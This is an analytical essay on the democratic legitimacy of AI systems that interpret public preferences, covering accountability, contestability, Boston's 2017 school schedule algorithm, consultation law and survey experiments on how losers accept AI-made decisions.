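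The text would also have to state what happens to cars, and on which days, or an official would still make the real decision. A final vote would cost as much as any other referendum, which removes one attraction of using AI. A town could save money by having a random sample of residents vote, or by holding a final vote only when enough people sign a petition against the text. With a petition, the losers would decide whether the result needed checking, if they learned of it in time to collect the signatures.

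## Who answers for the decision, and how losers can contest it

A resident who discovers that the software miscounted the letters about the main street still needs someone who can correct the mistake. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to justify a decision and face consequences for it. Contestability is the power of the people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reconsidered. A town can have either without the other. The mayor might resign over the street closure while the street stays closed, or an appeals panel might reopen it without anyone explaining why it was closed.

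### What losers keep after a vote

After the referendum, the 4,000 drivers still have people who can act for them. Councillors who opposed the closure can ask how much trade the shops have lost and propose exemptions. The leader of the drivers' campaign can tell them that they lost fairly. The drivers can also try to vote the council out, or go to court if the town broke its own rules for referendums.

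Losers will find it hard to remove the council because they are outnumbered. If all 4,000 vote against the mayor at the next election because of the street, they still need 1,001 of the people who wanted the closure, and those people have no reason to punish her for it. An election therefore makes the mayor answer mainly to the winners. It protects losers best when she has done something the winners would also object to, such as lying about the count. Courts can protect a minority of any size, but they usually consider whether the council had the power to close the street and followed the rules, not whether closing it was wise.

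When a council adopts a recommendation from an AI system, opposition councillors can still attack the decision, and voters can still remove the people who made it. Nobody can vote out, fine or disgrace the system. The town can stop using it, but that is closer to replacing faulty equipment than to dismissing an official. Only the people who commissioned the system, set its aims and adopted its output can bear a penalty.

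Losers are more likely to lack an organized opposition when an AI system interprets public preferences than when a referendum decides. A referendum has a campaign on each side, with leaders, known supporters and a motive to examine the result. In a Polis discussion, the software may find 20 residents who vote alike, but they may not know each other's names and have never chosen anyone to speak for them. A resident whose letter the Consult tool has misfiled is the only person on the losing side.

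### When a leader concedes

According to research by the political theorist Paul Corcoran, described in Poynter (2020), concession speeches are remarkably alike. The speaker says they have congratulated the winner, calls for unity, and asks supporters to accept the result but keep fighting for their cause. Supporters can therefore still think the other side's policy is wrong. Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress* describes a concession as a signal that the defeated candidate accepts the rules of democracy.

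In *How to be Gracious about Political Loss* (2022), Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner tested whether similar messages help after a policy decision. They ran three experiments in Sweden and Norway about a local ban on begging, and the third also asked about road charges for diesel cars. Losers who received a "good loser" message from their own political leaders found less fault with how the decision was made, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Good loser messages support democracy*. The Swedish experiment was part of a face-to-face survey of 1,194 adults (supporting information, *How to be civil about political loss*, 2020).

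The reason the messages worked is less clear. For the third experiment, *S.I. 10 Effects on losers* reports estimated effects on losers of 0.30 for a general good-loser message, 0.27 for one about the specific issue, and 0.22 for one in which a politician merely lamented the result. The standard errors, about 0.10, are too large to distinguish these effects. The effects also did not differ detectably between messages from a political leader and those from a local newspaper. Perhaps losers were responding to sympathy more than to a reminder that the process had been fair.

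Leaders can also move their supporters the other way. Florian Justwan and Ryan Williamson had Americans read a news story alleging election fraud, and Republicans' views of government and elections shifted more than Democrats' did. In the R Street Institute's *What's the Harm of Refusing to Concede?*, they attribute this to party loyalty, arguing that many Republicans were looking for a reason for their defeat other than unpopularity and that Donald Trump supplied one. Both sets of experiments measured what people thought after a brief message, so they provide little evidence of whether a concession would stop anyone from tearing down a barrier.

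When an AI system combines residents' opinions, the losing side may have nobody who can concede. The town could send every loser a courteous message, and the newspaper result suggests that this might help a little. But if the leader of the drivers' campaign accepts the count, her supporters also have some reason to think it was correct, because she had a strong motive to find a mistake. An automatic message gives them no such reason, because the town would send it whether the count was right or wrong.

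### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose the council buys software from a company to analyse residents' letters. The transport office writes the instructions and runs it, and the councillors adopt its recommendation to close the street. Later, somebody discovers that it recorded hundreds of opponents as supporters. Everyone involved has an excuse:

| Who | What they decided | Whom they can blame |
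|---|---|---|
| The company | Which model to use and how to test it | The office, for poor instructions and for not checking the results |
| The transport office | What to ask and how much to check | The company for the errors, and councillors for making the final decision |
| The councillors | To buy the software and close the street | The office for its advice, and residents for apparently wanting the closure |

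The excuses are effective because they are all partly true. The councillors' claim that they only did what residents wanted is a particular risk with an aggregation system. The claim would be reasonable after a referendum, since 6,000 people did vote for the closure, but when it rests on an automated summary, it is only as reliable as that summary.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that automation can move power to people whom nobody authorised to hold it. Building a system requires outside experts, and some of their technical choices are policy choices. For example, judges have used COMPAS, software that estimates the risk posed by criminal defendants, when deciding whether to detain them before trial. Stone and Mittelstadt think COMPAS transferred some of the state's power to its developer, Northpointe, and also changed the power of the judges.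 In the town, a company that decides how many letters make a theme worth reporting is making a choice that used to belong to officials.

A council can make the excuses harder to use by assigning responsibility beforehand. It can name an official who must approve the summary and answer questions about it, and require the company to keep records and hand them over. It can also require councillors to give their own reasons for closing the street, beyond the software's recommendation. The official might still approve the summary without reading it, but it would be clear who was responsible. A councillor can be at fault for relying on a bad model even if the company is also at fault for building it.

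### Whether accuracy or acceptance is enough

Stone and Mittelstadt think we should ask who authorised a system before asking whether it reports accurately what residents want or whether residents accept its results. People can be wrong about whether those in power deserve that power, just as the public admired Enron and Volkswagen before their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt consider such mistakes especially likely with automated systems because the systems seem objective, companies keep the details secret, and people stop questioning things they use every day.

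An AI system's accuracy doesn't give it the right to decide, because whether someone may hold power is a separate question from how well they use it and what they use it for. Stone and Mittelstadt ask readers to imagine a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. You would manage her money better, but that doesn't entitle you to take it over.

Stone and Mittelstadt then consider what could justify the power. Consent rarely does, because people often don't understand automated systems and can't avoid them. Public reason, which means justifying power on grounds that no reasonable person would reject, may work for basic rights, but reasonable people disagree about details such as which kinds of error are worse. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Legislators could set the rules for AI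 systems and leave the technical decisions to experts, much as they regulate insurers without setting each premium.

A defender of accuracy can reply that the friend's money is her own, while the main street belongs to everyone and somebody has to decide whether cars can use it. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, tie the legitimacy of power to whether it achieves better results than the feasible alternatives. The reply is a good objection to the example, but accuracy still seems insufficient. If a company took control of the barriers without asking anyone, residents would have a complaint even if it operated them exactly as most people wanted.

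Stone and Mittelstadt's argument also leaves room for some uses of AI. They assume that already legitimate powers need no further justification, so an elected council that uses software for advice may have all the authority it needs. The problem arises when the software or its maker changes who really decides.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a different objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that democracies should not expect citizens to defer blindly, which means obeying decisions made by people whose reasoning they can't control. She objects, among other things, to proposals to let citizens' assemblies make binding decisions. Members may resemble the public when they arrive, but they change their minds after hearing experts and talking to each other. Everyone else would then have to obey conclusions they haven't reached and may not share. The argument also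 applies to a model that predicts what residents would think if they had discussed the street closure for a weekend. Residents would have to take the prediction on trust, because they haven't had that discussion.

Lafont's critics can point out that nobody has time to examine every decision. People routinely rely on judges and central bankers, and this isn't blind if those officials have a good record and somebody can correct their mistakes. Lafont can accept much of this. She defends the right to challenge laws in court partly because it lets even a single citizen demand a public justification. Her objection is therefore strongest when a system's output is binding and nobody can appeal it. It is much weaker when a council treats the output as advice and has to defend its decision in public.

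Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari argued in 2022 that machine learning can fail a publicity requirement. On the theory they use, officials' decisions are democratically legitimate only if they serve the aims of elected lawmakers, rest on reasons that fit those aims, and are accessible to the public. A statistical prediction can match what lawmakers wanted without resting on any reason an official could give. Danaher's argument about opacity is similar, but Beckman and his co-authors also require a link between the reasons and what elected lawmakers decided.

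A council could reply that it closed the street for its own reasons, accidents and exhaust fumes, and used the software only to learn what residents thought. This is a good answer if the council would have kept the street open had the evidence about accidents been different. If it would have followed the software anyway, those reasons didn't determine its decision. Beckman and his co-authors don't reject every use of machine learning. They ask whether it replaces decisions that people could previously understand, and whether the institutions around it ensure that somebody gives reasons.

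Some legal scholars defend algorithms in government for the results they could bring. They rely on the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from reflecting what people want, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their common problems. They argue that populists appeal to the will of the majority while weakening the parliaments and courts that protect everyone else, and that algorithms could help resist populists by showing what a policy would do. For example, a government proposing stricter asylum rules might have to face an estimate of how many people the rules would send back to torture.

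These scholars don't want algorithms to choose society's goals. They require that citizens can understand the issues, that parliaments control which issues go to an algorithm, and that both can challenge the results. They also hope that algorithms will free policymakers from catering to voters' irrational concerns. That should worry anyone who might lose, such as a driver, because somebody could classify her objection as irrational.

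Winners and losers may also disagree about what counts as a good result. A model might predict that the closure would cut exhaust fumes by a fifth and add four minutes to a typical drive, but that prediction doesn't show whether the trade is worth making. Defenders of output legitimacy can answer that parliament would decide that. But then the authority comes from parliament, as it does for Stone and Mittelstadt, and the algorithm's good results are only a reason for parliament to use it.

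### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's school district had a new plan for school start times that was fairer than the existing one by several measures, but it lasted only 16 days. The district had asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build an algorithm for planning bus routes and start times together, since schools shared buses and changing one school's hours could affect many others. The district wanted teenagers to start later, because they need the sleep, and younger children to get home earlier. It also wanted to save money and distribute the best start times more equally.

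*Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports that under the existing schedule, white students were the only major group whose most common start time was between 8 and 9 a.m., and only 39% of them started then. The new plan would have given about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group a start in that window. But it would have changed 84% of start times, some by two hours or more.

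The Boston School Committee, the district's governing board, approved the policy on December 6. Some parents then learned that their children's elementary school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Others would have had to manage as many as three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters brought signs reading "Families over algorithms" to a committee meeting. In a letter of December 15, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the policy but announced ten more meetings and promised to look for solutions (reproduced in Brownsberger, 2017, *Boston School Hours*). A week later, Chang dropped the new times for the coming school year. He said in a statement that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (reproduced in WHDH, *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*).

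*What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, by Joi Ito, then a professor at MIT, describes a simulation in the Boston Globe that let readers see the trade-offs between cost, parents' preferences and students' health. The simulation suggests that a model could take parents' preferences into account, but it doesn't show how much those preferences counted when officials chose a plan.

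The district's documents suggest that families' preferred times counted for little. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee three weeks before the vote, summarises a survey of 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, who rated possible start times from 1 ("strongly dislike") to 7 ("strongly like"). Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but the district concluded that there was no consensus. It quoted a parent who suggested taking parents' preferences "largely off the table" and focusing on efficiency and students' biological needs. Families' preferred times are also missing from the priorities in Chang's letter, which are later starts for secondary schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, students with special needs or medical conditions, money for classrooms, and care before and after school.

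Boston is a poor example of AI turning public preferences into policy, because officials chose the aims after asking people for their views and then used an algorithm to pursue those aims. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) also emphasises that people made the final decision.

The district's reason for giving up on preferences was also weak. It pointed to a large elementary school where 76 parents had answered and where, for every possible start time, at least one parent liked it and at least one disliked it. This proves that no time would have pleased everyone, but that would be true even if 75 of the parents wanted to start at 8:30 and only one objected.

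The consultation was also smaller than it looked. The district reported engaging about 20,000 people, but its listed figures reach that total only if they include more than 10,000 website views. The size of the changes caused the revolt, but the survey asked parents how they felt about particular times, not about moving from one time to another or having three children on three schedules.

Observers disagree about who the losers were. Ito describes a photograph in which nearly all the protesting parents were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district. He had co-signed a newspaper article supporting the protesters, headlined "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked", but after meeting the modellers he decided that the plan would have been much better for most people. The photograph may not represent everyone who opposed the plan, however.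 Two civil rights organisations, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, also opposed it, so privileged parents did not simply defeat a plan that poorer parents wanted. The organisations argued that poorer households have less flexibility and would struggle to adjust.

Withdrawing the plan created other losers, including teenagers whose schools kept starting early. Citizens for Public Schools' *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee* says that nobody asked the students. That is an exaggeration, since the district reported meeting more than 100 of them, but it surveyed parents and staff, not students.

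Boston's use of an algorithm didn't stop parents from holding officials responsible. They put pressure on Chang, who eventually resigned, and on Mayor Marty Walsh, who appointed the School Committee. An election would have been too slow, because voters had given Walsh another four-year term just a month before the committee's vote. Goodman points out that families who disliked their new times had no formal way to appeal. They had to protest, which favours people who can spend an evening at a committee meeting.

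It is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the algorithm. In WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times parents push back* (2017), one parent said, "I question the human aspect of the algorithm", and wondered whether anyone had considered her school's disabled pupils. Ito also believes some people disliked having an algorithm make the decision. But a 7:15 start would probably have angered parents whoever had chosen it. The district kept the algorithm's redesign of the bus routes, which cut almost 50 unnecessary routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, so any dislike people had of algorithms didn't extend to everything the algorithm produced.

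Two of the Boston modellers later helped San Francisco set new school hours, which took effect in 2021. This time officials could use the software to explore different options. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports savings of more than $5 million a year. *Surprise?* (2023), which summarises 5,773 survey answers, reports that families rated their satisfaction with the new times at 3.26 out of 5 on average, while the average among African American families was 2.98. California had also passed a law requiring later starts from 2022, so San Francisco's parents had less to gain by fighting the change. The comparison suggests that an algorithmic schedule need not cause a revolt, but it does not show which of the many differences between the cities mattered.

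### Speaking up after the decision

After a decision, authorities can still influence how losers feel. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022), in *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, identify four things that might help: how an authority announces the decision, how it explains it, whether people can then respond, and whether it does anything to soften the harm. They tested these in two survey experiments on school closures with large samples of Swedish adults. They conclude that what happens after a decision can make it seem more legitimate, regardless of the process before it.

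This is good news for a council that has closed the main street and can't run the consultation again. It could explain its reasons, hear complaints and offer delivery permits. But if these steps work regardless of what came before, they could also make a badly run consultation seem legitimate. An authority can improve its image by listening politely even when it has no intention of changing the decision. Losers can contest a decision only if somebody who hears them has the power to reconsider it. Boston's parents got a chance to respond, but it was the withdrawal of the plan that satisfied them.

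English law gives people who answer a consultation something firmer than a polite hearing. In 1985, in a case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, the High Court accepted four requirements for a fair consultation. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, after one of the people who brought the case. A public body must:

- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
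- give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently
- allow enough time
- conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014, in a case against another London council, Haringey. The council had consulted residents about reducing help with their local taxes, and the court ruled the consultation unlawful because it gave the impression that there was no alternative. The court did not make the council consult again because the policy had been in force for so long. English law has no general duty to consult, so the duty usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice.

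A minister can take responses into account conscientiously without reading every letter, agreeing with the responses, or doing what most respondents want. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can rely on officials' summaries. But it rejected the idea that ministers automatically know whatever their officials know. If the law requires a minister to consider something, somebody has to bring it to the minister's attention. The same reasoning should apply when software writes the summary, since storing a letter in a searchable database doesn't mean the decision-maker has considered it.

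In England, the resident whose letter about her disabled mother and the pharmacy ended up under "parking" would have a serious legal argument. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the needs of disabled people, so a council that never learned of her point might have broken the law. But she would usually have to go to court within three months, and would first have to discover that the software had misfiled her letter. Judges must also normally refuse to overturn a decision if it is highly likely that the outcome for her would have been much the same, and the council would no doubt say that one letter among 2,000 would not have changed its mind.

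Lawmakers mostly wrote rights to an explanation for decisions about particular people, such as a refused loan. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows them, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The street closure doesn't fit, because councillors voted for it and it applies to everyone. The EU's AI Act also has an article on the right to an explanation, but its title limits it to "individual decision-making". France's Digital Republic Law covers partly automated decisions and makes large public bodies publish the rules of their algorithms, but only for decisions that affect individuals, and it provides no special procedure for challenging them.

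Data protection law might still help a loser indirectly. People can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, which could well include the theme the software gave a resident's letter. If a model cast a ballot for her, she could probably ask to see that too. She might then learn that the system had got her view wrong, but her own data wouldn't show whether it had misjudged the town's view. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale have argued that individuals are badly placed to challenge systems that affect large groups, and that organisations representing them could do it better if they had access to the data.

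People could contest a result more easily before it becomes final. Ohren and colleagues propose that AI systems for public deliberation include "meaningful frictions", deliberate interruptions that slow people down and prompt them to question the output. They explored the idea in four workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024. Workshops can produce promising designs, but they can't show how people would react to losing a binding decision.

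For written consultations, a simpler option is for the council to tell each resident which theme the software filed their letter under, allow two weeks for corrections, and have an official outside the transport office read every letter whose writer objected. The resident with the disabled mother would then see that her letter had been filed under "parking" and could object before the street was closed.

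## Experiments in which people lose to an algorithm

Suppose the council had let an AI system decide about the main street, so that the 4,000 drivers lost to software instead of to their neighbours. The experiments don't clearly show that the drivers would take it worse, as most people would probably expect, partly because the AI's job differs between studies. In some studies it makes the decision. In others it makes a proposal for officials to approve, shows people what others think, or helps run a discussion that ends in a vote. Someone who loses a vote after an AI-assisted discussion has still lost to other people, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would feel if an AI system had decided against them.

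### An algorithm that chooses the projects

The most surprising result comes from Spain. Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo, in *Either I win or nobody wins*, describe an experiment from July 2023 with 3,077 people aged 18 to 64. Participants imagined that their regional government had invited them to help spend 23 million euros, and each chose up to three projects from a list. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of four ways of deciding:

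- a majority vote
- a majority vote in which people also saw arguments
- a "transparent" algorithm that used everyone's votes to select the best outcome
- an "opaque" algorithm that selected the best outcome

In each group, half of the participants saw a result that matched their choices and half saw one that didn't. Everyone then rated how satisfied they were with the process and its result. Getting the projects they wanted affected their satisfaction far more than how the decision was made, as in the Swedish experiments by Esaiasson and his colleagues. Most of the differences between procedures appeared among the losers, who were significantly more satisfied when the opaque algorithm had decided than with either kind of vote or the transparent algorithm.

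Only the transparent algorithm used the participants' votes, so this result is not clear evidence in favor of secrecy. Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo report that satisfaction was lower wherever votes helped to select the outcome. Perhaps losers minded being outvoted more than they minded not knowing how the algorithm worked. To find out, researchers would also have to test an opaque algorithm that counts votes and a transparent one that ignores them.

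Losing a vote might feel worse than losing to an opaque algorithm for several reasons. A driver who loses a referendum learns that most of her neighbours wanted something she dislikes. She doesn't learn this when she loses to an opaque algorithm, and she may even assume that the calculation included costs or needs she didn't know about. Once she hears that the algorithm was adding up votes, she can see that the "best" outcome was just the popular one. Losers also tend to find fault with the procedure, as they did in the Irish experiment on repeated defeats, and this is hard to do with an opaque algorithm until somebody discovers a mistake.

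People may also value a vote mainly as a way to get what they want. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a laboratory experiment without AI in which participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax. The tax went to one of ten charitable causes, chosen at random unless participants paid for a say in the choice. The more influence each person could have, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most of them expected, correctly, that other people would choose causes they also liked. Engel concludes that they wanted influence to steer the money. If the Spanish participants felt the same way, a vote they lost did not give them what they wanted from it. That could explain why losers liked the vote no better than the algorithm, but not why they liked it less.

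Dislike of the winners might make up the difference. In summer 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025, *Ad Machina*) asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump first appointed the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. People were more willing to hand the decision to AI when told that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. The researchers estimate that coming to see him as an opponent's appointee raised support for AI by over 45%. But the Spanish participants didn't know the politics of the residents they lost to, so hostility between parties can explain their reaction only if they thought of those residents as opponents.

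None of these explanations has been tested directly. The experiment also measured satisfaction with an imaginary budget, not willingness to comply with a real one.

### Why the same people ranked AI last

The losers' preference for the opaque algorithm is even odder because the same survey found very little support for AI in government. In Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo's *Do we want to be governed by algorithms?*, respondents rated AI the worst way to make public decisions, behind elected representatives, experts and citizen participation. They mildly favoured it only for simple, routine tasks. Their opposition grew as decisions became more complex and more democratic, so they should have rated an opaque algorithm in charge of a participatory budget poorly.

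The two findings can both be true because they concern different questions. In the ranking, everyone compared ways of governing. In the experiment, each person saw only one procedure, and the finding about the opaque algorithm applies to those who had just lost. A driver can believe that residents should decide what happens to the main street and still resent losing to software less than losing to neighbors.

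People's judgments of an algorithm also depend on what they have in mind at the time. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment on hiring with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Those who first thought about whether human recruiters might discriminate were less worried about discrimination by AI. Spaniards who had just seen other people's votes defeat their favourite projects may have been less inclined to trust human decisions, though the Spanish experiment didn't examine this.

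The ranking may matter more to a council than the experiment. Participants in an experiment can't object to the procedure, because the researchers choose it. In a real town, somebody would have to propose replacing the vote with an opaque algorithm, and residents could reject the idea before anyone had lost a project. If the council went ahead despite their objections, the residents who opposed the change would have lost the dispute over the procedure as well as their projects.

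Attitudes may have changed since 2023. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, an article on surveys in the United Kingdom and Japan, reports that people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing over democratic decisions. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports a survey that points the other way. Jeff Sebo, who directs a centre on ethics and policy at New York University, attributed the results partly to people's growing comfort with chatbots, which can seem neutral and patient while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. People can trust AI more than the government without wanting it to govern, and the comparison may mostly reflect how little they trust the government. Still, many of the experiments on AI decisions took place before most participants had used a chatbot, so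 their results may not describe people in late 2026.

### AI proposals that officials approve

Governments mostly use AI for advice, so experiments in which it advises politicians are more realistic. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an early one, conducted in April 2019 with 572 volunteers from a German online panel. Everyone read about the European Union's annual budget and saw the same pie chart of spending. The text differed only in who had decided the budget: EU politicians, an AI system, or politicians who passed what an AI system had suggested. Participants knew that the two versions with AI were hypothetical.

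The table gives the difference from a decision by politicians alone, on five-point scales:

| What people rated | AI decides alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens could take part and have influence | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Whether it would achieve the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Whether they accepted the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

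People were less willing to accept the same budget when AI alone had decided it. When politicians had the final say, AI's involvement had no detectable effect on acceptance or perceived fairness. It did make people feel that citizens had less influence, though they rated that influence at only 1.90 out of 5 even when politicians decided alone.

AI did much worse here than among the Spanish losers, probably because the studies measured different things. Starke and Lünich measured how people judge a procedure when nothing has gone wrong for them, since they did not ask participants which budget they wanted or tell them that they had lost. They also compared AI with politicians, while the Spanish researchers compared it with a vote by other citizens.

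For *With AI through the energy crisis?* (2026), Lünich, Roth and Starke asked 1,205 Germans in summer 2022 to read about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites, using data that included how far local people accepted wind power. In the other, a citizens' council proposed them. The regional authority had to approve the proposals in both versions. Respondents thought citizens had slightly more influence through the council, but the researchers found no difference in how fair the process seemed or how willing people were to accept the decision.

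That is encouraging for a council that wants to use AI to collect opinions, but respondents may not have noticed much difference between the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the role of technology at about 3.6 with the AI system and 3.2 with the citizens' council. They rated the role of groups such as residents and politicians at about 3.6 with the AI system and 3.9 with the citizens' council. Such small differences were unlikely to affect acceptance much. The researchers also did not tell anyone that a turbine would stand near their home. They cite a survey in which 50% of Germans accepted wind farms in general but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of where they lived. A planner would need the consent of people who accept wind farms in general but not that close to home.

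In both experiments, human oversight consisted only of a statement that politicians or officials had approved the AI's proposal. Neither tested whether people would mind if the officials approved everything without looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) suggests that they might. Its 1,198 participants considered uses of AI in taxation, welfare and bail decisions. Reading about AI's efficiency increased their trust in government but made them feel that citizens were losing control. Some participants instead read that outsiders could not assess the system, that the government had come to depend on it, or that people could not contest its decisions, and both their trust and their sense of control fell. When the researchers asked whether the government should use more or less AI, 49% of the answers were "less" and 19% were "more".

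Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether advice from an algorithm changes how much people blame the judge who receives it, in two survey experiments using three representative samples of Americans. They found no support for the expected shifts in blame, whether the judge followed the advice or rejected it. If the same is true of councillors, they would avoid little blame by telling angry drivers that the software had recommended a road closure, and could reject a bad recommendation without attracting extra blame.

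### Explaining the decision to losers

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested with 929 adults in Germany whether explanations make an AI system's decisions easier to accept, as designers often expect. Participants believed that they and 40 other people were trying out an AI system that would allocate kindergarten places, garden plots, tasks at work and working hours, but the system and the other people were fictional. Each participant entered their preferences, waited while the others supposedly did the same, and then received the decisions, which gave them what they wanted in two of the four cases.

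One group of participants received no explanation. A second group read a short list of the factors the system had used. A third group got a technical explanation, with a diagram of a neural network and a table of how many people had wanted each option.

People were far more willing to accept a decision that gave them what they wanted, but the explanations made no difference. The answers about acceptance were roughly 300 times as likely under a statistical model that ignored the explanations as under one that took account of them, which is stronger evidence than a simple failure to find an effect. The researchers had expected explanations to matter more to losers, and found strong evidence against that too.

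The participants lost out on a garden plot, and an explanation may add little when people understand that there aren't enough plots for everyone. Someone who loses on a question of public policy, such as a driver who thinks the street closure is unjust, might care more about the reasons. The explanations also gave people no way to verify the result, so the experiment doesn't show that losers would be indifferent to a recount.

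Other attempts to reassure people have also had little success. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and others in which information about ethical safeguards barely changed people's trust. The economist Martin Abel found that workers considered evaluation by AI less fair and less transparent than evaluation by people. Telling the AI system to use the same criteria as human evaluators did not help. Abel suggests that people doubt whether machines can make subjective judgments. If so, no description of the criteria would satisfy them.

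### Showing losers the people who disagree

AI can also help losers understand the people on the other side while leaving the decision to a vote. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 181 American online workers. First, an AI interviewer talks to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on three questions of employment policy. A display then shows each interviewee as a small figure, positioned by a language model's prediction of how strongly they would support a proposal. Clicking on a figure opens a short life story with recordings from the interview. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive both the interview and the display, only one, or neither.

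Participants voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, considering race and gender in hiring, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones. Those in the display groups then explored the display, listening to about six minutes of recordings on average. Finally, all 181 participants saw a page showing that the supposed majority had decided against them on all three proposals.

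The display raised losers' trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations (90% range 0.41 to 1.01) and their understanding of how it came about by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to comply, which is closer to consent, rose by 0.34, but the evidence for this increase is weaker (range 0.04 to 0.64, p = .06). Participants' support for the proposals did not measurably change, so persuasion does not seem to explain these effects.

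However, these figures are for people who had not done the interview. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it also reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. The model's predictions might also have put some of them off, because interviewees could see where it had placed them and it matched people's initial views only 82% of the time on average. Either way, if a town used both the interview and the display, the display might build less trust among the residents who had given interviews than among those who had not.

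The comparison also favors the display, because people who didn't see it got only an announcement with a brief justification. Several of them told the researchers that they wanted to know how others had voted and why. A simple table of votes with a few written reasons might have produced much of the improvement. The experiment can't separate the effect of the voices from that of the life stories or the picture of overall support. But in the experiment on kindergarten places and garden plots, a table of other people's preferences didn't increase acceptance, so the human stories may matter.

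The display gave participants a false picture of public opinion. The recordings came from real people, but to make each defeat believable, the researchers selected which profiles each participant saw. Someone who supported the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that leaned against it, while an opponent saw a crowd that leaned in favour. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages "were not real", but then heard their own recording in the display and decided that the profiles must be genuine. Another participant, who had not seen the display, correctly said the process was "rigged".

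Misleading people was a practical way to make everyone lose, and an ethics board had approved the study. But because of the deception, the rise in trust was only a rise in perceived legitimacy. Participants had no better reason to accept the results after seeing the display than before. A council could use the same method to win acceptance for a policy that most residents oppose, by choosing which real interviews to show.

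### AI in an online assembly

Billen and Bernhard-Rump, in *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, studied people who lost a vote after discussing the issue with each other. They recruited 1,552 people in Germany for a simulated citizens' assembly, which discussed either euthanasia or the sale of alcohol online for ten days and decided by majority rule. They used AI to influence what participants read and replied to.

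The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the discussion platform. In one, AI suggested opposing views that people could respond to. In another, it picked out comments that were well argued and constructive. Two others had the same features but selected at random, and the fifth had no extra features. The random versions are a useful control because drawing attention to any comment, even one chosen at random, might change a discussion.

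Winners accepted the decision more than losers did, but this gap was smaller among people who thought the discussion had included diverse views. The version that suggested opposing views tended to make discussions seem more diverse than most other versions did. The researchers describe the overall effects as modest.

There is good evidence that AI can slightly change how diverse a discussion seems, but weaker evidence that this makes losers more accepting, because the researchers could randomly assign the platform but not people's impressions of the discussion. A participant who is generous towards opponents may notice more of their arguments and also find it easier to lose to them. People who felt that the assembly had ignored their side may have been right, and may also have had good reason not to accept the result. Even so, ten days of discussion about euthanasia is a harder test than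 either a paragraph about an imaginary budget or the calm weekend in Longueuil.

### When people have something to lose

People may be bad at predicting how they would react to an algorithm. Research on paid work can check this by observing how workers behave when they lose money. Margalit and Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers through an online platform in 2023 and offered some of them a better-paid task. Either an algorithm or a member of staff told each worker whether they had got it, and everyone then did the same work, whatever their pay. Workers whose assignment came from an algorithm were less satisfied with it and put in less effort. But the experience had not changed their views on AI in public policy when the researchers asked about them several days later.

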